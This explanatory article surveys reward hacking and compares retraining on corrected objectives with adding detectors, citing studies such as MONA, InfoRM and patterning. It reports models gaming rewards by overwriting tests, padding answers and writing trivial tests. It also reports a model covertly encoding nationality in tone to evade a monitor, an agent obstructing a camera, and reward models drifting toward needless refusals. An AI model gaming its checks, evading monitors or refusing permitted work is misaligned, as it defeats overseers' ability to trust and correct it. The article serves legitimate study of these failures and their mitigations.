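# Changing the Objective or Adding Detectors: Two Responses to a Known Proxy Failure in AI

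## Proxy failures and the two ways to respond

AI developers can seldom directly measure the qualities they want in a system, such as helpfulness or sound judgement. Instead, they train and judge the system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as annotators' ratings, another model's score or the share of unit tests that a program passes. A proxy failure occurs when a system does better on the proxy but no better, or worse, on what the proxy stands for. For example, a chatbot may win higher ratings by flattering its users, or a coding model may get past its tests by overriding them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists both among recent findings from the training of leading companies' models.

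Developers who know about such a failure can respond in two ways. They can change the objective by correcting the quantity that the system learns to increase and then retraining the system. Or they can keep the system and add detectors that flag suspected failures for a person or another program to act on.

### Objectives, reward models and policies

An objective is the quantity that training pushes a system to increase. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the objective is a reward, a number the system receives after it acts. Other kinds of training push down a loss, which is an objective with its sign reversed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. Its only actions are to turn the heater on or off, and the rule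 that maps the current temperature to an action is called the policy. The policy starts close to random, and over many trials the actions that earned points become more likely. With a language model, the policy is the model itself, the prompt takes the place of the temperature, and a whole answer counts as one action.

A reward for good answers to people's questions is harder to write down than a reward for a thermostat, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a second model to provide it. Developers first train a language model on example answers until it follows instructions. They then show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, the language model (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

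The middle stage is where many flaws enter. As Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, set it out, the usual reward model treats the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ as

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Nothing in the procedure separates the reasons for a choice. If annotators often picked the longer answer because it happened to contain more, a reward model that gives credit for length as such will fit their choices rather well.

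The final stage then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the policy's answers over a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which compares the policy with a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage. It averages, over the policy's answers, the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the policy than under the reference model. This average is zero when the two models behave alike and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this difference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty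 is used because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a penalty of this form in 2026.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), describes two sources of reward besides human preferences. Some developers replace human annotators with an AI judge, and the policy then inherits the judge's blind spots. Others use programmatic checks, such as unit tests or a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. The results of these checks are harder to dispute, but the checks are narrow, since a correct final answer earns full reward whether the model derived it or guessed it.

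### When optimisation breaks a proxy

Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the objective instead of doing the intended task. Laidlaw's *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* uses the common example of a boat-racing game, in which the boat collects points by repeatedly crashing into a wall instead of finishing its laps. Such cases are easy to recognise but hard to define. A system trained on a reward unrelated to the goal will perform poorly, but it would be odd to call this a proxy failure, because the reward was never a reasonable proxy. Almost any proxy also leads to a policy that falls somewhat short of the ideal, so a definition must specify how large a shortfall counts as reward hacking.

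Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, settle both points by comparison with a reference policy, which stands for the behaviour that the designers had in mind, or had data on, when they chose the proxy. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the proxy and $J(\pi,R)$ for the true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. Reward hacking occurs when

$$\mathrm{corr}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\tilde R, R) > 0 \qquad \text{and yet} \qquad J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)$$

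for a policy $\pi$ that training has optimised for $\tilde R$. In words, the proxy tracks the true reward as long as the reference policy is acting, and optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. An earlier definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues reject as too restrictive, counted a proxy as unhackable only if it equalled the true reward up to scaling.

Their traffic simulation illustrates the criterion. A few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is negative total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. But a policy optimised for average speed parks its cars across the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits. True reward fell from about −2,300 under the reference policy to about −57,000. In a language-model experiment, the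 same team used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Optimising the proxy with no penalty lowered true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, while adding the ordinary KL penalty at its best setting raised it slightly to 16.8.

The criterion is hard to apply in practice because it requires the true reward, which nobody has outside a simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues found that even their large reward model could be hacked under enough optimisation. The criterion also judges a policy by its average reward, so a policy can exploit a flaw in many of its answers and still outperform the reference model overall. People who examine single outputs therefore generally use the looser sense of the term.

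Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that over-optimises a reward gets better at earning it on new prompts as well as old ones, so detecting the problem requires a measure other than the reward model used in training.

### An invented example

Suppose a reward model scores an answer's quality from 0 to 10, then adds one point for every hundred words. The reference model might give any of three answers to a user's question. The numbers here are made up.

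| Answer | Words | Quality | Length bonus | Reward | Share of the reference model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 50 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| Complete | 200 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 45% |
| Padded | 900 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 5% |

The complete answer has the highest quality, but the padded one gets the highest proxy reward. The reward still looks sound on the reference model's own answers, where its correlation with quality is about 0.77, because the padded answer is rare and the complete one scores higher than the brief one on both reward and quality. Training that maximises the reward alone produces a policy that always pads. This policy's quality is 3, below the reference model's average of 5.75, and the result is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' criterion.

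A KL penalty lessens this. The policy that maximises the RLHF formula gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, it pads 86% of the time and average quality is 3.7. With $\beta = 2$, it pads 22% of the time and average quality is 6.7, which is higher than before training. Padding has still more than quadrupled in the second case, but this doesn't count as reward hacking under the criterion.

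Suppose the developers change the objective by removing the length term. The rewards become 4, 8 and 3, the complete answer wins, and retraining moves the policy towards it. The repair works this well only because the example assumes a true quality score. A real reward model only estimates quality, and its estimate has flaws. If that estimate added six points for headings and bullet lists, and the padded answer was full of them, that answer would score 9 and win again. This is bias substitution, in which developers remove one flaw from a reward and training then exploits another flaw correlated with it. How often this happens when developers correct real rewards for length is an empirical question.

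Alternatively, the developers can leave the reward and the policy unchanged and flag every answer above 400 words. The rule catches the padded answer but does not produce a better one, so the developers still have to decide what to do with flagged answers. If the system drafts several answers and delivers the highest-scoring unflagged one, the user gets the complete answer. But a 390-word answer of quality 7 would score 10.9 and be delivered instead, and the rule would flag a sound answer to a question that needs 600 words. A lower limit would catch more padding but also flag more sound answers.

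### Kinds of detector and their errors

A word limit is about the simplest possible detector. Most detectors in current research examine a model's internal state, its text or its behaviour on set tasks.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version, which takes the activations at one layer for each token (a word or part of a word), multiplies them by a learned set of weights, and averages the results into a single score. If the score passes a threshold, the probe flags the text. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds very little computation. But it needs labelled examples of the failure, which may be scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and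 Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam and dishonesty on one to ten positive examples, and found that adding many negative examples worked better on average than keeping the two classes equal. They concede that spam is an easy concept for a modern model. A subtle form of reward hacking may be harder.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or flags another model's outputs. It needs instructions but no special training. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six models a task and a response and asked each for the probability that the response was reward hacking. The types of reward hacking included padding a response to make it longer.

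Statistical tests flag unusual outputs. Miao and colleagues use a specially built reward model to map the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning. They then measure how far each new answer lies from that group, relative to the group's spread, and flag it if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would lie that far away. Such a test needs no description of the failure in advance, but it can also flag a good answer of a new kind.

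An evaluation is a set of tasks that developers run to see how a model behaves. It usually measures how often a model behaves a certain way, rather than judging a single output. For reward hacking, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends reporting whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many runs there were, what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted once the loophole was closed. An evaluation score is also a proxy, so developers who use it to select models can run into the failures that the evaluation was meant to expose.

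A detector's true positive rate is the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of sound outputs it wrongly flags. Adjusting the threshold to catch more failures usually means wrongly flagging more sound outputs, so researchers often fix the false positive rate first. Tyagi and Heimersheim report the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and Wong and colleagues set their thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate. When failures are rare, even a 5% rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Among 10,000 outputs with 100 real failures, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% raises 90 correct flags and 495 false ones.

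Real detectors vary widely. In Quan and colleagues' test, the false positive rate ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. For the four strongest judges with full results, the true positive rate was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on long records of tool use than on the other material. The cause is unclear because the two groups of data differ in several ways, but a single overall accuracy figure would have hidden the gap.

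### Four places where a detector can act

The same detector can do quite different work depending on where developers put it.

A detector used as a penalty in training lowers the reward of flagged outputs. In the invented example, deducting five points from answers above 400 words brings the padded answer down to 7, below the complete answer's 10. Deducting one point leaves it at 11, still ahead. Wong and colleagues distinguish a thresholded penalty, which deducts a fixed amount from every flagged output, from a graded one, which grows with the detector's score. In their coding task, code that runs gets 0.5 points and passing the tests adds another 3, so a model that overwrites the tests gets 3.5. With a deduction of 3 points and a simulated detector that is right 90% of the time, the expected reward of a hack falls to 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. A genuine attempt succeeds about 35% of the time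 and is falsely flagged 10% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. This is higher than the reward for hacking, provided that the detector's mistakes stay random.

Screening also happens during training, but it drops flagged outputs without penalising them. The algorithm in Wong and colleagues' experiments samples 16 answers to each prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards, leaving out any flagged answers. Training therefore neither directly rewards nor directly discourages the flagged behaviour, but answers the detector misses still affect learning in full.

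A pre-release check examines a model after training has ended. Developers run the check on a set of prompts, count the flags, and decide whether to release the model, investigate further or go back to training. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can run slow, compute-intensive diagnostics on a frozen model because no user is waiting for an answer.

The last place for a detector is in deployment, as an alarm that monitors the released system. Google DeepMind has put probes of this kind into Gemini to detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes target misuse by people rather than a proxy failure, but the mechanism is the same. When the score passes a threshold, the system can do something other than continue its answer. An alarm suits rare failures, because if the policy pads every answer, an alarm that blocks padded answers leaves the user with no answer at all.

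Only the check and the alarm leave the trained model as it is. A penalty changes the reward itself. If $d(x,y)$ is the detector's output and $\lambda$ is the size of the deduction, training now maximises

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, d(x,y),$$

and the detector has become part of the objective. The policy can raise this new reward by giving up the failure, or by failing in a way that the detector does not register. Which of the two happens depends on the detector and on how developers apply it, and experiments with penalties and screening have found both. Wong and colleagues track how far the merger has gone with a quantity that they call monitor reward dominance: the average size of the penalty divided by the rest of the reward, over the first 20 steps of training.

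Some tools serve both responses to a proxy failure. Miao and colleagues use their distance measure to flag suspect answers and, in a separate step, as a training penalty on answers that stray too far. Developers likewise use the KL divergence both as a penalty and to monitor training. Once a measure is part of the reward, a good reading on it is weaker evidence, because training has pushed directly for that reading. Developers therefore usually keep a held-out detector, which they don't use in training, to check the result. In the invented example, a team that has penalised answers above 400 words learns little from counting how many still exceed that length. It could learn much more from readers' quality grades that were never used in training.

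## The case for changing the objective

A detector can catch some of the failures that an objective encourages, but the objective still encourages them. Suppose a coding model gets full reward for overriding its tests, and a monitor catches nine out of ten cases. The tenth still gets full reward, and further training on that reward makes the behaviour more likely. People who favour changing the objective want developers to remove the incentive, so that undetected failures are no longer rewarded either.

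*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the point with two chatbot habits, opening too many answers with "Certainly" and stating guesses as fact. A single test that counts the openings can correct the first habit, because dropping the word barely lowers a model's scores on other tests. Adding a single test for false statements is less effective against the second, because most mainstream benchmarks reward guessing and developers still use them to select models.

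A second argument concerns failures that nobody can see. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), describes the usual remedy for reward hacking as "patching", in which developers notice bad behaviour and change the reward that encouraged it. Patching does change the objective, but only after someone has recognised the failure. Farquhar and colleagues expect future systems to learn strategies that their overseers can't follow, so they want a training method that gives a system no reason to learn them.

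### A reward model with a bottleneck

Miao and colleagues designed InfoRM, the reward model behind their outlier test, to ignore features that are irrelevant to people's preferences, such as sheer length. It compresses each answer into a summary (a list of numbers) and computes the score from the summary alone. Write $X$ for the answers, $S$ for their summaries and $Y$ for the annotator's choice. Training aims to maximise

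$$I(S;Y) \;-\; \eta\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term grows as the summaries get better at predicting the choice. The second is the information that the summaries carry about the answers beyond what the choice accounts for, and $\eta$ sets how much that information costs. This trade-off is known as an information bottleneck.

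Neither term is easy to compute, so Miao and colleagues maximise a lower bound instead. A language model with an extra output layer turns each answer into a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over possible summaries. Training draws a summary $s$ from that distribution, and a small network $g$ converts it into a score. For a preferred answer $x_w$ and a rejected answer $x_l$, the quantity to maximise is

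$$\log \sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) \;-\; \eta \sum_{x \in \{x_w,\,x_l\}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(S \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first part is the ordinary fit to annotators' choices. The second is a penalty that grows as each answer's distribution moves away from a standard bell curve, which is the same for every answer. If all the distributions matched this curve, the summaries would contain no information about the answers, and the reward model could not tell the answers apart. To distinguish two answers, it has to move their distributions away from the curve, which increases the penalty. Training keeps the moves that improve prediction by more than they increase the penalty.

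This still allows a preference for length, since length can help predict annotators' choices. But once the summary captures what an answer contains, length adds little information and may not justify the penalty for including it. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model.

The summaries also provide a new penalty for the policy, based on the distance that Miao and colleagues use to flag unusual answers. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the summaries of answers from before reinforcement learning, the distance of a new answer is

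$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)},$$

known as the Mahalanobis distance. If ordinary answers typically vary by 0.5 in one direction and by 4 in another, a shift of 2 counts as 4 in the first direction and as only 0.5 in the second. Training the policy then maximises $r(x,y) - \gamma D(s)$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Miao and colleagues call this IBL, for information bottleneck latent regularisation. The ordinary KL penalty works on the probabilities of individual tokens, so it discourages unfamiliar wording even in a good answer. IBL leaves the policy free to reword an answer as long as the summary stays within the usual range.

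Miao and colleagues use the same distance to measure how badly a policy is hacking its reward. If ordinary summaries follow a bell curve in many dimensions, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, which the researchers use to set their 1% cut-off for flagging an answer. Their Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP, is the share of the policy's answers that they flag. During training with a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply, so developers can use the rise as a signal to stop. However, they need InfoRM to do this, because outliers in a standard reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. In this case, the detector depends on a change to the reward model's objective.

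Miao and colleagues checked the link between hacking and outliers on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and on fifteen datasets. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they showed known symptoms, such as excessive caution, irrelevance or repetition, and the hacked answers consistently lay much further out than the normal ones. They also compared answer quality for the same four models on four test sets, with GPT-4 picking the better of two answers. For two of those test sets, the table shows how often policies trained with InfoRM won and lost against policies trained with a standard reward model and the ordinary KL penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

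| Language model | Helpfulness, InfoRM alone | Helpfulness, InfoRM with IBL | Harmlessness, InfoRM alone | Harmlessness, InfoRM with IBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4% won, 9.9% lost | 66.3% won, 9.6% lost | 34.9% won, 28.4% lost | 42.8% won, 16.1% lost |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1% won, 12.1% lost | 71.2% won, 6.9% lost | 25.1% won, 27.3% lost | 42.1% won, 18.8% lost |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% won, 9.1% lost | 76.1% won, 8.8% lost | 37.6% won, 32.9% lost | 45.2% won, 20.2% lost |
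| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% won, 14.7% lost | 64.8% won, 11.3% lost | 29.7% won, 37.8% lost | 33.9% won, 27.1% lost |

InfoRM, the better reward model, was enough by itself for a large lead on helpfulness. On harmlessness, InfoRM alone lost more often than it won with two of the four models, and it took the lead only when the IBL penalty was added. So the policy still needed to be restrained, even with a better reward model.

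These win rates are stronger evidence than the low MOP of policies trained with IBL, because IBL directly reduces the distance used to calculate MOP. But GPT-4 both judged the answers for the win rates and labelled the hacked answers, so both tests would miss any flaw it overlooked. InfoRM's gains in judging unfamiliar answers were more modest. With Llama2-7B, its accuracy on RewardBench was 68.7%, compared with 64.9% for the standard reward model. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model favours good content over attractive style, InfoRM gained between 0.4 and 1.2 points, depending on the language model.

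### Reweighting the preference data

A more direct way to reduce a reward model's bias toward style is to change how much each training example counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) point out in *Patterning in Practice* that the preferred answer in open preference datasets is the longer one 56% to 63% of the time, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. They trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, which presents answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The model's accuracy was 87.6% on Easy comparisons, where the correct answer has the richer style, 70.6% on Normal ones, where the styles match, and 42.4% on Hard ones, where the incorrect answer has the richer style. The Hard result is below the 50% expected by chance.

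Their method, called patterning, starts by estimating how each training pair contributes to this gap. Wang, Donoway and Murfet sample 400 slightly altered versions of the trained reward model. For each version they record the loss $\phi_i$ on each part of RM-Bench and the loss $\ell_j$ on each training pair. They then compute

$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big],$$

where $L$ is the average training loss and the covariance runs over the altered versions. If versions that fit pair $j$ unusually well also tend to do well on Hard comparisons, $\chi_{ij}$ is negative for Hard, and giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

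The next step is to choose a target $d$ for the changes in loss. The main experiment used +2 for Easy, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard. Raising the Easy loss on purpose looks odd, but a model that ignores style must lose the help that style gave it there. The weight of each pair is then

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{+} d)_j,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change and $\chi^{+}$, a generalised inverse of the matrix $\chi$, picks out the smallest reweighting that should move the losses in the chosen direction. Finally, Wang, Donoway and Murfet retrain the reward model on the reweighted data. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

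Averaged over five runs, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points to 56.6%, while Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points to 73.6%. Normal accuracy, where style can't help or mislead, fell slightly from 70.6% to 69.1%. The retrained model was much less swayed by style, but no better at recognising a good answer. The weights reflected more than length, since their correlation with the difference in length was only −0.23. A simpler reweighting by length alone overcorrected, leaving Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy, and reduced performance far more on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2.

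The intervention also reduced accuracy on the Easy version of RM-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless and should be answered, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. Accuracy on these fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Because every weight belongs to a particular training pair, Wang, Donoway and Murfet could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs in which annotators had preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them, so retraining partly taught the model to prefer refusals. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the fall from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the gain on the Hard version. A finer target, with separate losses for five subject areas, nearly eliminated the fall. However, its Hard gain was smaller, at 10.2 points, and it lowered the RewardBench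 2 score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

The weights transferred well to other sizes of Gemma 2, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 points on the 27-billion-parameter model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points. Reusing the weights matters because estimating them took about 2,000 GPU-hours. Wang, Donoway and Murfet made the judge less biased but did not train a policy on the corrected reward, so their results don't establish how a policy would respond to it.

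Better data can improve a reward model much more than reweighting can. Wang, Donoway and Murfet reproduce scores for a reward model of similar size from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. That model was trained on 40 million preference pairs and scored 93.5% on Hard comparisons and 96.9% on Normal ones. Few teams can collect that much data, and reweighting mainly appeals to those who have to work with the preferences they already have.

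### Rewarding steps by approval

A reward model that scores each output accurately can still reward a bad plan. Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy that earns high reward only because at least two of its steps work together. An agent might weaken a check in one step and exploit the weakness in the next. Each step may look acceptable on its own, and early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones.

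Their method is called MONA, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and step $i$ earns reward $r_i$. Leaving aside any discount for delay, the two methods choose the action at step $i$ to maximise

$$\text{ordinary training: } \; r_i + \mathbb{E}\big[r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T\big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; r_i + a_i .$$

Here $a_i$ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the step leads to. An agent trained with MONA therefore learns to take steps that the overseer expects to help, whereas ordinary training teaches it to set up later rewards by any means that work.

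An agent might first write tests for a program and then write the program. Suppose a grader checks that the tests are correct but ignores how much they cover, so it awards 0.9 to both a thorough set and a trivial one. The agent's program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the first step with 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for thorough tests and 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 for trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits the first step with only its own score of 0.9 in both cases, which removes the advantage of trivial tests even though nobody has noticed that they are trivial.

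Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the same grades for both methods. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and its programs did badly on high-quality, held-back tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the held-back tests. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

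In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model stopped triggering the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with doubt. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's did not, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

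In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid the information in tone. They suspect the model tended not to mention nationality from the start. The reward for correct decisions was therefore enough to produce the hidden signal without pressure from the monitor.

The third experiment was a grid world in which an agent was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera, and then scored twice. An agent that optimised only the next step did not learn to do this. Adding noise to the approval signal made the task harder to learn with a short horizon. Even with heavy noise, though, there was some planning horizon at which the agent did the job without blocking the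 camera.

The protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based the approval for each rewrite on whether a frozen copy of the decision-maker reached the right decision from it. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites, because doing so influenced the frozen copy's decisions.

MONA's main drawback is that it also rules out good strategies that an overseer would not recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. They prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the true future value of each step under ideal play, but a real overseer cannot judge that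 value perfectly. MONA also does not help with hacks that need only one step. A chatbot can still flatter its user, and the programming agent can still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Tests can reward single-step failures too, most clearly guessing. Kalai and colleagues trace some of a model's false statements to its initial training on text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The model could still avoid false statements by answering "I don't know." Whether it learns to do so depends on later training, which developers adjust partly based on benchmark scores.

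Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so even a wild guess raises the expected score. For example, two models might take a 100-question test on which both can answer 60 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40. The model that answers "I don't know" to those 40 scores 60. The one that always guesses scores about 70, so a leaderboard would rank it higher even though it makes about 30 false statements.

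The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for errors. Let a wrong answer cost $k$ points, with "I don't know" still worth zero. The expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,k .$$

Suppose the test designers want answering to be worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. The expected score must then be exactly zero at $p = t$, so

$$t - (1-t)\,k = 0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad k = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

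For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. At 80% confidence, a model's expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so it should abstain. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that would make answering worthwhile from about 67%.) On the 100-question test, the model that abstains when unsure still scores 60, while the one that guesses falls to $60 + 10 - 90 = -20$.

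Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add two conditions to this practice. The instructions for each question should state the confidence threshold for answering, so that one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. If the threshold is hidden, models have to balance accuracy against the number of questions they answer without knowing how heavily errors are penalised. The penalty should also go into the established benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate test for hallucination, however good, would leave the other benchmarks rewarding guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. It is unclear whether benchmark owners will change their rules.

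The arithmetic shows which behaviour scores best, but Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new rule to see whether it learns that behaviour. The model would need a usable sense of its own confidence, and the evidence on this is fairly encouraging. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, though less closely afterwards. Training rewards may need correcting as well as benchmarks. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit that preference.

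### Must developers know the flaw first?

One objection is that nobody can correct an objective without knowing what is wrong with it. If finding the flaw takes a detector, then changing the objective can fix only the flaws that detectors find. Farquhar and colleagues accept this for patching, which assumes that overseers can recognise bad behaviour, that designers can write a fix that doesn't break the agent, and that they can replace the running system before serious harm occurs.

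The methods above need different kinds of knowledge. InfoRM needs the least, because its bottleneck discards whatever doesn't help predict annotators' choices, without anyone having to identify it first. Miao and colleagues report that it reduced needless refusals as well as excess length, without a separate correction for either. But the method assumes that the annotators' choices are correct. If annotators reliably prefer confident errors, confidence helps predict their choices, and the bottleneck will tend to keep it.

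Patterning requires a benchmark that exposes the flaw, but not an explanation of its cause. Wang, Donoway and Murfet suggest that developers could target flattery by contrasting more and less flattering examples. They expect flattery and reward hacking to be harder to target than style, because both are more entangled with real signs of quality. A benchmark also reveals only what its designers thought to vary. Researchers found the collapse on harmless prompts because RM-Bench happened to include them. Correcting a known bias may also cause bias substitution, in which another bias takes its place, and the new one may not be covered by any benchmark.

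Kalai and colleagues can identify the flaw they describe without detecting when a model is guessing, because the incentive to guess follows from the scoring rule. Graders still have to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is harder for a biography than for a birthday. Several of the benchmarks use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark confident but incorrect guesses as correct.

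MONA goes furthest in meeting the objection. The overseer only has to judge whether each step looks useful, and doesn't need to foresee or detect a multi-step hack. That judgement can be narrow. In the loan experiment, the approval covered only whether the rewrite mentioned nationality. But the judgement must be sound for each step by itself, so developers must keep the steps small enough to evaluate. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for systems far more capable than those of early 2025. They thought people could probably still detect and patch reward hacks in the early 2025 systems, and advised developers to increase monitoring and detection for those systems before resorting to MONA.

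## The case for keeping the system and adding detectors

Developers who favour detectors hold a position close to that of Farquhar and colleagues, who advise monitoring present systems before changing how they learn. These developers doubt that anyone can write down everything that makes an answer good. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that the reward for a chatbot's answer has to combine correctness, helpfulness, safety, company policy and users' preferences, and that this mixture can push a model towards behaviour nobody wanted. Recognising a failure is often easier than defining a good answer. For example, a lawyer can establish that a cited case does not exist without being able to define a good legal brief. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, OpenAI researchers Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that checking one fault a model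 has admitted is easier than searching an answer for every fault it might contain.

A team can also attach a detector to a system already in use, adjust its threshold or remove it without retraining the model. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, object that many remedies for reward hacking require a complete redesign of the reward, which is impractical once a system is in use. Detectors can add very little computation. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), a probe took 1 to 7 milliseconds to check a response that took 4.3 seconds to generate. A flag can also come with evidence, such as the suspect sentence or the training step at which a habit appeared, which developers can use to decide whether and how to retrain.

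However, recognition is not always the easier task. Shihab and colleagues built six detectors that together found 81.7% of the reward hacking experts had labelled in games and simulations, and 78.4% of their flags were correct. But two of the six compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which researchers can measure in a game but seldom in a chatbot.

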